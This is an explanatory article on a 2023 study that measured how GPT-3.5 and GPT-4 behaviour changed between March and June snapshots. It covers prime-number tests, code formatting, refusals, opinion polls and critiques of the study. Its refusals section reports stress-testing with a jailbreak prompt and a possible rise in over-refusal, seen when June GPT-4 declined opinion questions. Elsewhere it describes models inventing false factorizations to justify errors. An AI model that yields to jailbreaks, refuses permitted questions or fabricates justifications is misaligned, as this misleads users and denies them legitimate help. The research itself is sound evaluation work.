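# Measured drift in ChatGPT's behavior between March and June 2023

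## What did the study compare, and why did people suspect that GPT-4 was getting worse?

In 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT ran on two large language models, GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-4, which OpenAI launched for paying users in March of that year. Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. In July 2023, the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford University and Matei Zaharia of the University of California, Berkeley, published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of both models. They found large differences on several tasks. The best known was a steep fall in GPT-4's score on a test with prime numbers. Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. Whether the paper proved this depends on what OpenAI changes when it updates a model and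 on what the researchers measured.

### How a model changes while its name stays the same

OpenAI builds a model like GPT-4 in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which takes months for the largest models. It can then continue a passage but does not hold a conversation. The second stage, fine-tuning, is cheaper and trains the model to respond in a chat style and decline requests that the company does not want it to fulfil.

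In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) point out that companies fine-tune a model regularly but never repeat its pre-training. They also distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do given some suitable prompt (the text someone sends it), from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Most of the later dispute depends on this distinction. Capabilities come from pre-training, while fine-tuning strongly affects behavior, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect a model's capabilities to stay largely the same over time and its behavior to vary a good deal.

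That expectation is about chatbots in general, and OpenAI disclosed too little about its updates for outsiders to check whether it held for GPT-4. The effects of an update could also still be large. Narayanan and Kapoor write that fine-tuning can suppress capabilities as well as bring them out. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou compared fine-tuning to gene editing, where a change with one aim can have effects elsewhere. A large model may contain hundreds of billions of internal numbers, and its developers often cannot match any one of them to a single trait. Researchers call the outcome drift, meaning a change over time, for better or worse, in how a model service under one name responds to the same prompts.

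Drift depends on how developers access the models. Their software sends prompts and receives replies through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), and each request must name a model. The general name "gpt-4" points to the latest version. Developers can instead keep using a snapshot, a fixed and dated version such as gpt-4-0314 (14 March 2023) or gpt-4-0613 (13 June 2023). A developer who names a snapshot has "pinned" the version, and OpenAI promised in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs.

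In the same post, on 13 June, OpenAI announced the June snapshots and said that every application using a general model name would move to the new version on 27 June. Users of OpenAI's forum explained the risks of using either a general or a dated name in the thread *How to check gpt-4 model version?*. Code that calls a general name switches to each new release, while code that calls a dated name may stop working when OpenAI retires that version.

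### Complaints, a rumor and a denial

The discontent began before the June update. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) traces it to forum posts in May. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Vice President Denies They're Making ChatGPT Stupider* quotes a 3 June post in which a developer likened GPT-4 to a Ferrari that had turned into an old pickup truck after a month. Some complaints became more specific after the June snapshots came out. Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* collects posts from 14 to 20 June. One developer tested the new GPT-3.5 and found it much worse in French. Another got garbage from a prompt layout that used to work, and a third reported a "very noticeable drop in memory, logic and reasoning" in GPT-4 too.

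Some of these posts may describe a model that had not changed. OpenAI described the June release as its first update to these models. If that is right, a developer who used GPT-4 through the API on 3 June was still using the March version. The user who noticed the drop in reasoning also reported it for "4-0316", probably the March snapshot, which OpenAI said it had not changed.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, the company regularly adjusted how the model worked on the ChatGPT website, and many reports described a gap in quality between the website and the API. Harrison Dupré writes that most of the people complaining paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Their impressions may have been correct, but nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the April version of the website to check.

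By July, many users thought OpenAI had quietly replaced GPT-4 with something cheaper. On 12 July, in *The world's most-powerful AI model suddenly got 'lazier' and 'dumber.'*, Business Insider's Alistair Barr reported that GPT-4 had been slow and expensive at first but had become faster and, according to users, worse. Sharon Zhou, the head of a startup that helps developers build language models, and other experts suspected that OpenAI now sent each question to one or more of several smaller models. They called this a mixture of experts, a design that makes each reply cheaper by using only part of the network for any one input.

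Supposed leaks about GPT-4's design seemed to support the suspicion that it was getting worse. One startup founder wrote that it had 16 expert models, and the hacker George Hotz had said eight. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, guessed that the leaks were roughly accurate but had no confirmation. He thought that OpenAI seemed to be giving up some quality to save money, but called this anecdotal. Even if the leaks were accurate, a design that GPT-4 had from the start could not explain a decline in June. Gizmodo reported another version of the rumor, in which OpenAI was building up GPT-3.5 because the smaller model was much cheaper to run.

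OpenAI did not answer Barr's questions before his article ran. On 13 July Peter Welinder, the company's vice president of product, responded on Twitter, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." He wrote that each new version was smarter than the last, and his working hypothesis was that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed. He asked for examples, and Business Insider reported that several people said they had sent him some. Another user pointed him to a startup founder who had seen worse results in data labeling. Welinder attributed one case to a bug. His hypothesis fits the API complaints of May and early June, when by OpenAI's account nothing had changed, but it fits the case of the developer with the French prompts less well, because he or she was testing a new model against an old one.

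The paper appeared five days after the denial, and people who already believed the rumor read it as confirmation. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that Zaharia confirmed he and his co-authors were not suggesting that OpenAI had degraded the model on purpose. He and Zou told Gizmodo that none of their findings pointed explicitly to large changes beyond fine-tuning, and that they were not claiming that OpenAI favored GPT-3.5 over GPT-4.

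### The design of the comparison

The complaints nevertheless prompted the study. Zou told VentureBeat that he and his colleagues had seen many anecdotes about changing behavior and wanted to check them systematically. They put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared the replies.

Although the paper's title refers to ChatGPT, the researchers tested the snapshots through the API, not the ChatGPT website that most subscribers were complaining about. Snapshots stay fixed, which made the comparison clean and allowed anyone to repeat the tests for as long as OpenAI kept both versions running. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reproduced part of the work, thanked the researchers for making that easy. With only two snapshots per model, the study could measure a difference between two dates but couldn't establish a trend.

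The researchers kept the default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, and set the temperature to 0.1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most probable word, and at higher values it picks less probable words more often. At 0.1, a model gives much the same reply each time, so a large gap between two versions is unlikely to be due to chance. Some randomness remains. When the researchers ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the same opinion survey, the two runs disagreed on 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June one.

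The researchers gave each task one main score, and also recorded the length of the replies and the share of questions on which the March and June answers differed. That share can reveal changes that the main score misses. If a new version corrects ten old mistakes in a hundred questions but makes ten new ones, its accuracy stays the same even though 20 of its answers have changed. A developer who relied on the old answers will notice the difference.

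In its fullest form the paper covers eight tasks:

| Task | Main score | In the first version? |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | Accuracy | Yes |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range (numbers that lead to 1 if one keeps adding up the squares of their digits) | Accuracy | No |
| Sensitive or dangerous questions | Response rate: the share of questions that the model answers directly instead of declining | Yes |
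| Multiple-choice questions from opinion polls | Response rate | No |
| Writing code for programming exercises | Directly executable: the raw reply, submitted unedited, runs and passes the problem's tests | Yes |
| Questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, which the model looks up through an add-on program | Exact match with the right answer | No |
| The US medical licensing exam | Accuracy | No |
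| Visual puzzles in the form of colored grids | Exact match | Yes |

Only some of these scores measure whether an answer is right. A lower response rate on dangerous questions may be what OpenAI intended, and a model can write correct code that fails the executable test because of extra formatting. So "worse" means something different from row to row. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

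### Four dates for one paper

The authors posted the first version, which had four tasks, on 18 July 2023 and revised it on 1 August, after the criticism from Narayanan and Kapoor. The fullest version, dated 31 October, includes all eight tasks and a separate set of tests on how well the models follow instructions. Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, recorded the paper's publication in the Harvard Data Science Review in March 2024. A short workshop paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts Over Time*, covers only mathematics and code.

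The reported figures depend on the version of the paper. GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number test fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in the July version, and from 84.0% to 51.1% in the October version. The news reports of July 2023 and the critique by Narayanan and Kapoor use the July figures, which Scientific American was still printing in August.

### OpenAI's note of 20 July

Two days after the paper came out, OpenAI added a note to the top of its June announcement. The note did not mention the study. The company wrote that it looks at a large number of metrics before releasing a model, and that most of them had improved, but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". It said it let developers pin a version for this reason. It also admitted that its evaluation methods were imperfect and invited developers to send in their own tests.

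The note is consistent with Welinder's tweet if "smarter" means better on most measures. It is more careful than the tweet, and it says that an update can make a model worse at something. Outsiders could not check how many measures had improved, or by how much, because OpenAI had not published benchmark results for every update.

In the note, OpenAI also promised to keep the March snapshots available until at least 13 June 2024, instead of retiring them on 13 September 2023 as planned. Under the old schedule, OpenAI would have retired the March GPT-4 before the authors finished the October version of their paper, and others could not have repeated the expanded tests.

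Some developers were less concerned about whether GPT-4 had declined than about how little they were told about changes to the model. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, doubted the decline and thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off. But he said that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here", and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

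OpenAI had announced the new versions two weeks before switching to them. In that June post, it described function calling at length, a new feature that lets a model return structured data for other software to use. It also promised that GPT-3.5 would follow system prompts more reliably. But the post didn't mention the changes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou went on to measure, so it gave developers no warning of them. Zaharia told Gizmodo that OpenAI could be more open about its updates, while Zou doubted that users wanted that much detail. OpenAI now publishes dated release notes for its models, with entries into July 2026. Under the policy on its *Deprecations* page, it must give at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster schedule.

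## Did GPT-4 lose the ability to recognize prime numbers?

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. All other whole numbers above 1 are composite. Checking a number by hand means dividing it by every prime up to its square root. If any division leaves no remainder, the number is composite, and otherwise it is prime. For 17,077, an example from Chen and colleagues, this takes 31 divisions, by the primes from 2 to 127. The researchers chose the task because it is easy for people to understand but still requires reasoning.

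### Five hundred primes

In the July version of the study, the researchers asked each snapshot about 500 numbers. The prompt asked whether the number was prime and told the model to "think step by step" before answering "[Yes]" or "[No]". Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

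All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". Without doing any mathematics, a program could have scored 100% by always printing "[Yes]" or zero by always printing "[No]". The fall in accuracy could mean that GPT-4 had lost an ability, or only that it had switched from one habitual answer to the other.

The primes came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which used only primes because the researchers were studying what happens after a model gives a wrong answer. GPT-4 said that 9,677, which is prime, was not, and gave the false explanation that 13 × 745 = 9,677. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it does not. They used the term "snowballing" for cases where a model commits itself to an error and then makes up further errors to justify it.

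An all-prime set suited Zhang and colleagues because they needed wrong answers that came with a claim they could check. A model that mistakes a prime for a composite will usually give a false factorization, while one that mistakes a composite for a prime has no factors to give. GPT-4 got 374 of the 500 primes wrong when asked directly, and in 346 of those cases it rejected its own factorization when shown it separately. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues needed to know whether the model could tell primes from composites, which they could not learn from a set containing only primes.

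### Products of two primes

Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the problem within days. For *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they multiplied pairs of primes to make 500 composite numbers in the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. They excluded any number with a factor below 30, because a model could have identified many of those as composite from the last digit alone, since every large number ending in an even digit or 5 is composite. The last digit of 1,147, which is 31 × 37, doesn't show whether the number is composite.

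On these numbers, March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", as it had on the real primes, and June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. With the two sets combined, every snapshot got roughly half of the questions right, and Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were "equally awful". In Scientific American, Kapoor guessed that OpenAI's fine-tuning data after March may have happened to contain fewer primes and more composites, which would have changed GPT-4's default answer from "yes" to "no".

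Narayanan and Kapoor also read the replies. When asked about 19,997, the March version of GPT-4 listed the primes it had to check and then stated that none of them was a divisor, without showing any division. They wrote that in most cases the models "merely pretended" to run the check, but acknowledged that the line between checking and pretending was unclear. They would count a printed remainder for each possible divisor as clear evidence of reasoning, but considered it a gray area if a model went through the divisors one at a time and only asserted that each one failed.

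Their experiment shows that March GPT-4 could not find the factors of hard composites, but it is weaker evidence that the model was guessing. A product of two different primes has only one divisor in the range that needs checking. A model that does thirty divisions and makes a mistake on that divisor will conclude "prime", and so will a model that does no divisions. Easier composites, on which an error-prone calculation would still find a factor, could help distinguish failed calculation from guessing.

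### The revised test

The rebuttal was aimed at the July figures. In the August revision, Chen and colleagues kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites, which they drew at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, though less steeply, and the paper's counts also allow a separate score for each kind of number:

| Snapshot | Primes right | Composites right | All 1,000 numbers |
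|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

The scores on primes match those of July except for March GPT-3.5, whose score is now twice as high.

On this test, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. June GPT-4 did barely better, because it called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite. (The paper's text gives the share as 99.7%, but the two figures it adds, 49.9% and 48.8%, total 98.7%.) So for the June model, the new data support what Narayanan and Kapoor had found.

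The March model recognized 70.4% of the new composites but almost none of Narayanan and Kapoor's. The most likely reason is that most of the new ones were easy. There are 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and 11,401 of them, or 67.4%, end in an even digit or 5. A program that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would get every prime right and about 67.4% of the composites, for an overall score of about 83.7%. March GPT-4 scored 84.0%. On a test that paired the same primes with Narayanan and Kapoor's composites, the program would score exactly 50%.

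This calculation is not in the paper. It shows that a crude rule is enough to reach 84.0%, but not that GPT-4 used the rule. The score is therefore limited evidence that GPT-4 could recognize primes. A program that could also recognize multiples of 3, which requires only adding up the digits, would get 82.4% of the composites right. March GPT-4 scored well below that on composites, so it must have missed many numbers with very small factors.

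Chen and colleagues picked eight numbers at random and read March GPT-4's replies to them. They judged the logic mostly sound and found seven of the eight conclusions correct. The model correctly identified all five primes. It also correctly rejected two of the three composites, 16,450 because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. It called the third, 4,323, prime, although it equals 3 × 1,441. Checking only the last digit of each number would give the same eight answers.

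The text of the replies is better evidence that the model was calculating. For 4,323 it went through the odd numbers and primes and wrote that dividing by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder". The quotient is right, but there is no remainder. It made the same mistake with 11, which goes into 4,323 exactly 393 times. For the prime 9,241 it wrote out 21 quotients to four decimal places. Fifteen are correct, and the other six are off by less than one, which is still enough to make the model miss a factor. Text that only imitated calculation would be unlikely to contain so many correct decimals, and this comes close to the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for.

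The model was less thorough for two of the five primes, 19,997 and 7,937, where it only listed the divisors and declared that none worked. When the researchers repeated the question about 19,997, it printed a quotient for each prime from 3 to 139. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore quoted a real reply, but March GPT-4 also gave other kinds, even for the same number.

The released replies could show how far the model relied on easy cases. About a third of the 500 composites should end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the last digit alone doesn't reveal that they are composite. If March GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime, its success came from checking last digits, but if it found factors for a good share of them, it was doing more than that.

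### The missing steps

The average length of GPT-4's answers to the prime-number questions fell from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June. Since "[No]" is four characters long, the June model was giving its verdict and almost nothing else, although it was prompted to reason first. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this too.

To find out how much the written steps mattered, Chen and colleagues asked the same questions again without the instruction to think step by step. They later did the same for a second mathematical task, counting happy numbers:

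| Snapshot | Primes test, steps not requested | Primes test, steps requested | Happy numbers, steps not requested | Happy numbers, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | 27.6% | 48.2% |

On the primes test, the instruction raised March GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points and June GPT-4's by 0.1. The text of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* still gives two outdated figures, a 0.1-point loss for June GPT-4 and a 6.3-point gain for March GPT-3.5. Both come from the table in the paper's August version. The authors corrected the table in October but didn't update the text.

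Zhang and colleagues explain why working in steps should help. A language model produces its reply one piece at a time and does a limited amount of computation for each piece. Under standard assumptions in computer science, checking whether a large number is prime takes more sequential operations than the model can do for a single piece. A model that begins its reply with "Yes" or "No" therefore answers before it has finished the check, but if it writes out the divisions first, it can use each result to produce the next part of the reply.

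Their own test supports this. GPT-4 got 374 of the 500 primes wrong when they asked directly, but only 37 when they added "Let's think step by step". Some of that gain may come from a greater tendency to answer "prime", because GPT-4 would naturally give that answer after listing divisions and finding no factor, even if the divisions were wrong. Since every number in the set was prime, the test can't separate this tendency from a better ability to recognize primes.

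The same numbers do count against Kapoor's guess that the default answer had flipped. Zhang and colleagues published in May, so they were presumably using the March version. That version already called about three-quarters of the primes composite when it answered without writing out steps, though it tended to answer "yes" when it wrote them out. June GPT-4 leaned even more heavily toward "no", but the larger change was that it now skipped the steps when the prompt asked for them. Fine-tuning on a different mix of primes and composites would not obviously cause that change.

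GPT-3.5 had a different problem. In March it tended to write "[No]" first and reason afterwards. For 17,077 it began with "[No]", found no divisors, and concluded that the number was prime. The researchers scored this as wrong because the formal answer was "[No]". The June version reasoned first and answered last. Part of GPT-3.5's improvement therefore came from moving its answer to the end, though it also became less accurate on composite numbers.

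### Happy numbers

In the prime-number test, a model could do well by ruling out numbers by their last digit and guessing "prime" for the rest. There is no comparable shortcut for identifying happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly summing the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 is happy because the sums are 1 + 81 = 82, 64 + 4 = 68, 36 + 64 = 100, and 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Other numbers enter a loop that never reaches 1.

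Chen and colleagues asked 500 questions of the form "how many happy numbers are there between 7,306 and 7,311?" The answer here is two (7,306 and 7,309). Most of the intervals contained between six and ten numbers, so answering correctly takes dozens of small sums. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. The June version answered "1" to most of the questions, and a program that always answered "1" would score about 33%. The researchers repeated the test with shorter intervals of four to seven numbers and found the same pattern.

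March GPT-4's 83.6% accuracy is hard to explain as guessing, since giving the same answer every time would score far lower. The model is also unlikely to have memorized which numbers are happy, because it got only 27.0% right without written steps, below the June version's 32.0%. The instruction to reason raised its accuracy by 56.6 points, and the simplest explanation is that March GPT-4 carried out the sums as it wrote them down and used the results.

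This is the best evidence against calling the four models "equally awful" in general. Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to a paper that did not yet include the task, and their verdict may still be right for numbers like 1,147. The two results are also compatible. Checking for happy numbers requires only squaring single digits and adding a few small numbers, while checking the hard composites requires accurate division by numbers like 31 or 97. A model that follows the right procedure but often makes mistakes in division would do well on happy numbers and badly on the hard composites.

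### What other prompts might have shown

June GPT-4 did not write out the steps in the happy-number test, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would have done if it had. It may have lost the ability to carry out the procedure, or it may equally have kept the ability and stopped responding to one common phrase. To tell which, a researcher would have to find prompts that made June GPT-4 show its work, for instance by asking for each quotient on a separate line before any answer, and then compare it with the March version on both primes and composites. Neither the study nor the rebuttal reports such an experiment.

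In a small replication, a GitHub user called m9e took 100 of the original primes, added a system message telling the model that it was an expert mathematician and a careful reasoner, and lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0. June GPT-4 got about 60% of the primes right instead of 2.4%. March GPT-4 stayed above 90%, and both versions of GPT-3.5 came close to 100%.

The small difference in temperature is unlikely to explain so large a change, which suggests that the original result depended heavily on the exact prompt. March GPT-3.5's jump may have another cause. m9e extracted the answers with an AI tool, which may have used the conclusion at the end of a reply, whereas Chen and colleagues used the "[No]" at the start.

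But the replication has the same flaw as the July study, because all 100 numbers were prime. The new system message may have led June GPT-4 to work through the divisions, or it may just have made the model more likely to answer "yes". Including even a few dozen composites ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

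## What changed on the other tasks, and did the AI Index 2024 report it correctly?

The two mathematics tests drew most of the attention, but the study had six other tasks. GPT-4's main score fell on four of them and rose on two:

| Task | Questions | What the score counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 50 | Unedited replies that run and pass the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
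| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion polls | 1,506 | Direct answers | 97.6% | 22.1% | Up 2 points |
| Multi-step questions | 7,405 | Exact matches with the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| Medical exam | 340 | Right answers | 86.6% | 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles | 467 | Exact matches with the right grid | About 25% | 27.4% | Up 2 points, to 12.2% |

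Of the four declines, only the one on the medical exam is simply a drop in the share of correct answers. The other three depend on how the model formatted its replies or whether it answered at all.

### Code that worked once the formatting was gone

For the programming task, Chen and colleagues took the 50 newest problems that LeetCode, a website for programming practice, rated "easy". They chose new problems because a model's training data may include solutions to older ones. Each prompt gave the problem description and a Python template, and told the model to generate only the code. The researchers sent the whole reply to LeetCode's automatic judge and counted it as directly executable if it passed the judge's tests.

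GPT-4 passed 26 of 50 coding problems in March and 5 in June. By June it had begun to put three backquotes and the word "python" before its code and three more backquotes after it. Chat windows use these marks to display code in a box, but Python treats them as an error. When the researchers removed everything that was not code and retested the answers, March GPT-4 still solved 26 problems and June GPT-4 solved 35, or 70%. GPT-3.5's score dropped from 11 to 1 before this cleanup, but rose from 23 to 24 after it.

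The June model's programs were probably better than the March model's, but this isn't certain. The test had only 50 problems, and the 18-point gain is a little under twice its standard error (the typical size of chance variation).

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that the original scoring did not check whether the code was correct, only whether it formed a complete program with nothing extra, and so counted the newer model's attempt to be more helpful against it. The first part is not quite right under the definition in the October version of the drift paper, which also required LeetCode's judge to accept the answer. But a correct program inside formatting marks scored the same as a wrong one, and the corrected figures support the objection.

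Chen and colleagues accepted that the code had become more correct, but replied that ignoring the instruction to generate only code was still "a problematic change in behavior". They have a point too, because software that passed GPT-4's replies straight to Python would have worked about half the time in March and rarely in June. Its developers might have had trouble finding out why, but once they knew, they could have removed the marks with a line or two of code.

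### More refusals

The researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and labeled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June. They also repeated the questions inside a popular jailbreak prompt, a text meant to make a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse. With this prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June.

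Both of GPT-4's declines are improvements for anyone who wants a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. But they also noted that GPT-4 explained its refusals less. In March it often gave a paragraph of reasons, while in June it gave a short apology, and the average reply shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140.

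The test included no harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, so it can't show whether the June model had become too cautious. The opinion survey suggests it may have. Its 1,506 multiple-choice questions came from public opinion polls, and the researchers added the instruction "Pick the best single option". March GPT-4 nearly always picked one. When asked about the future standing of the United States, for example, it answered that the country would become less important in the world. June GPT-4 called the question subjective and said that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

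Whether this is worse depends on the user. A social scientist studying the political leanings of language models would have lost more than three-quarters of the answers, but a company that doesn't want its chatbot to take sides would welcome the change. GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question, but 27% of its choices changed between March and June, far more than changed between two runs of the same snapshot.

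### An agent, an exam and some puzzles

The largest gain came on questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. For these, the researchers used a ready-made agent from LangChain, a popular framework for building software on language models. An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as a search, and feeds the results back to it. This one could process only replies in a fixed format, with the name of an action followed by some text.

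March GPT-4 often failed to keep to this format. In one example, it correctly worked out that two people were both Democrats but formatted the answer incorrectly, and the agent returned an error message. The March score of 1.2% is therefore a poor measure of how well the model could answer such questions, much as the June score of 10% is a poor measure of its programming ability. The researchers rescored the code after removing the formatting problem, but they reported no such correction for the agent, so it is unclear how much of the 36.6-point gain came from better answers and how much from better formatting. GPT-3.5's score fell, and in one case the June version failed to find information that the March version had found.

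The medical exam comes closest to a plain test of knowledge. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, or about 14 of the 340 questions, though a caption in the paper gives the drop as 4.5%. The two versions gave different answers to 12.2% of the questions, or about 41. A net loss of 14 means that at most about 28 answers went from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. If each of these changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, a net loss this large would be unusual, though not extraordinary. The June replies were also much shorter. In the example printed in the paper, June GPT-4 skipped the reasoning steps the prompt had asked for, so part of the loss may have the same cause as its drop on the happy-number test.

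GPT-3.5's accuracy on the exam changed by less than one percentage point, even though 27.9% of its answers changed.

Both models improved slightly on the visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the model has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers gave the models the grids as arrays of numbers. June GPT-4 still failed some puzzles that the March version had solved. The paper has incompatible figures for how many replies changed. According to the text, over 90% were identical, but according to a caption, over 60% changed.

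### Did GPT-4 become worse at following instructions?

Chen and colleagues' broadest explanation for the declines is that the June version of GPT-4 followed instructions less well. This fits the missing steps in the mathematics tests, the extra marks around the code and the refusal to pick an option in the survey. To examine this separately, they added tests to the October version of the paper that measured only whether a model followed simple instructions.

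The largest change was in answer extraction, where the model had to format its answer so that a program could find it in the reply. GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, partly because the June version capitalized a letter. This could matter to a developer, since a program that searches for an exact string will fail if one letter is capitalized, but it is weak evidence that the model had stopped following such requests. In the prime-number test, the same June model usually put its answer in square brackets, as the prompt specified.

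Compliance with three simple formatting instructions barely changed (−2, +4 and −1 percentage points), but it fell by up to 24 points when the researchers combined instructions. The combined tests are better evidence of a real weakness, because the June model followed each instruction about as well as before and had trouble only when it had to follow several at once. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change.

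The agent result does not fit the explanation, because the LangChain prompt also contained a formatting instruction and the June version did far better with it than the March version. Training for function calling, which also requires structured replies, may have helped the June model keep to the agent's format, but the researchers did not test this.

It is therefore too broad to say that GPT-4 became worse at following instructions in general. It seems more likely that the update gave it new defaults, such as short answers to mathematics questions and code formatted for a chat window, and that some instructions no longer overrode them. OpenAI presumably wanted the refusals of dangerous questions, so those don't need this explanation.

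### The AI Index passage

The AI Index is a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) covers the study in a short passage and a chart in its chapter on technical performance. The passage says that performance "declined on several tasks" and gives three examples: June GPT-4 was 42 percentage points worse than the March version at generating code, 16 points worse at answering sensitive questions and 33 points worse on certain mathematical tasks.

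The subtractions are correct, but the first two descriptions are misleading. The share of directly executable replies fell 42 points, from 52% to 10%, because of the marks around the code. Once the researchers removed those marks, June GPT-4 was 18 points better at generating code than the March version. The chart is more precise than the passage, since it labels the task "Code Generation and Formatting" and the score as directly executable.

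The 16 points are the fall from 21% to 5% in direct answers to questions that a model should not answer. Presenting this as a decline in performance reverses the result, because it counts each additional refusal of a harmful question as a failure. Chen and colleagues titled that part of their paper "Safer but Less Rationale". Stanford HAI could have reported the shorter explanations as a loss, but the 16 points do not measure those.

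The third figure is accurate, but it comes from the prime-number test alone, while the passage refers to mathematical tasks in the plural. The passage omits the larger and better-supported fall of 48.4 points on happy numbers.

The passage mentions none of GPT-4's gains, but the chart shows them, including the rise from 1% to 38% with the LangChain agent. The chart covers only GPT-4, so neither it nor the passage includes GPT-3.5's large improvements in mathematics. The chart also gives 23% for the June opinion survey, while the paper's text gives 22.1%.

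The AI Index passage also does not mention Narayanan and Kapoor. Its web link points to wording that appears only in the October version of the paper, which already contained the corrected code scores and cited their critique. The critique was eight months old when Price noted the paper's journal publication in March 2024, and the AI Index came out after that.

Stanford HAI got several things right. It used the revised prime-number figures rather than the far more striking ones from the first version, and it printed the sample size for every task. It said only that weaker instruction following "potentially explains" the declines. The evidence also supports its advice that regular users should be mindful of changes, whether or not the models became less capable.

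Another chart in the same chapter shows the overall ranking on HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford. In January 2024, the June snapshot of GPT-4 ranked first with a mean win rate of 0.96, and GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model, ranked second with 0.83. The chart does not include the March snapshot, so it doesn't show whether the update made GPT-4 better or worse. But a reader who saw only the passage on the study would not have guessed that the June version still ranked first.

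### An error in the press, and what later editions covered

News reports made different mistakes. In the Fortune article *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem …*, Confino (2023) reported that GPT-4 had recognized 17,077 as prime "97.6% of the times it was asked" in March and 2.4% of the time in June. In fact, the researchers had tested GPT-4 on 500 different numbers, and 17,077 was the example they printed.

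The difference matters because, at the low temperature the researchers used, repeated questions about one number would normally produce a score near 0% or 100%. The mistake also hid the flaw in the July test, because readers who thought the test used only one number had no reason to ask whether the set included composites.

However, Confino's account of what the study meant was closer to the authors' own than the AI Index's was. He quoted Zou as explaining that tuning a model to improve some tasks can have unintended consequences for others, and as saying the main message was that such drifts do happen. The AI Index copied its main numbers correctly but described two of them as measuring something they did not.

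Some short accounts did mention the improvements. *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported in *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* that some prompts gave better results than before and some worse. It also reported Narayanan and Kapoor's objections, including their claim that the researchers had not checked whether the code did what it should.

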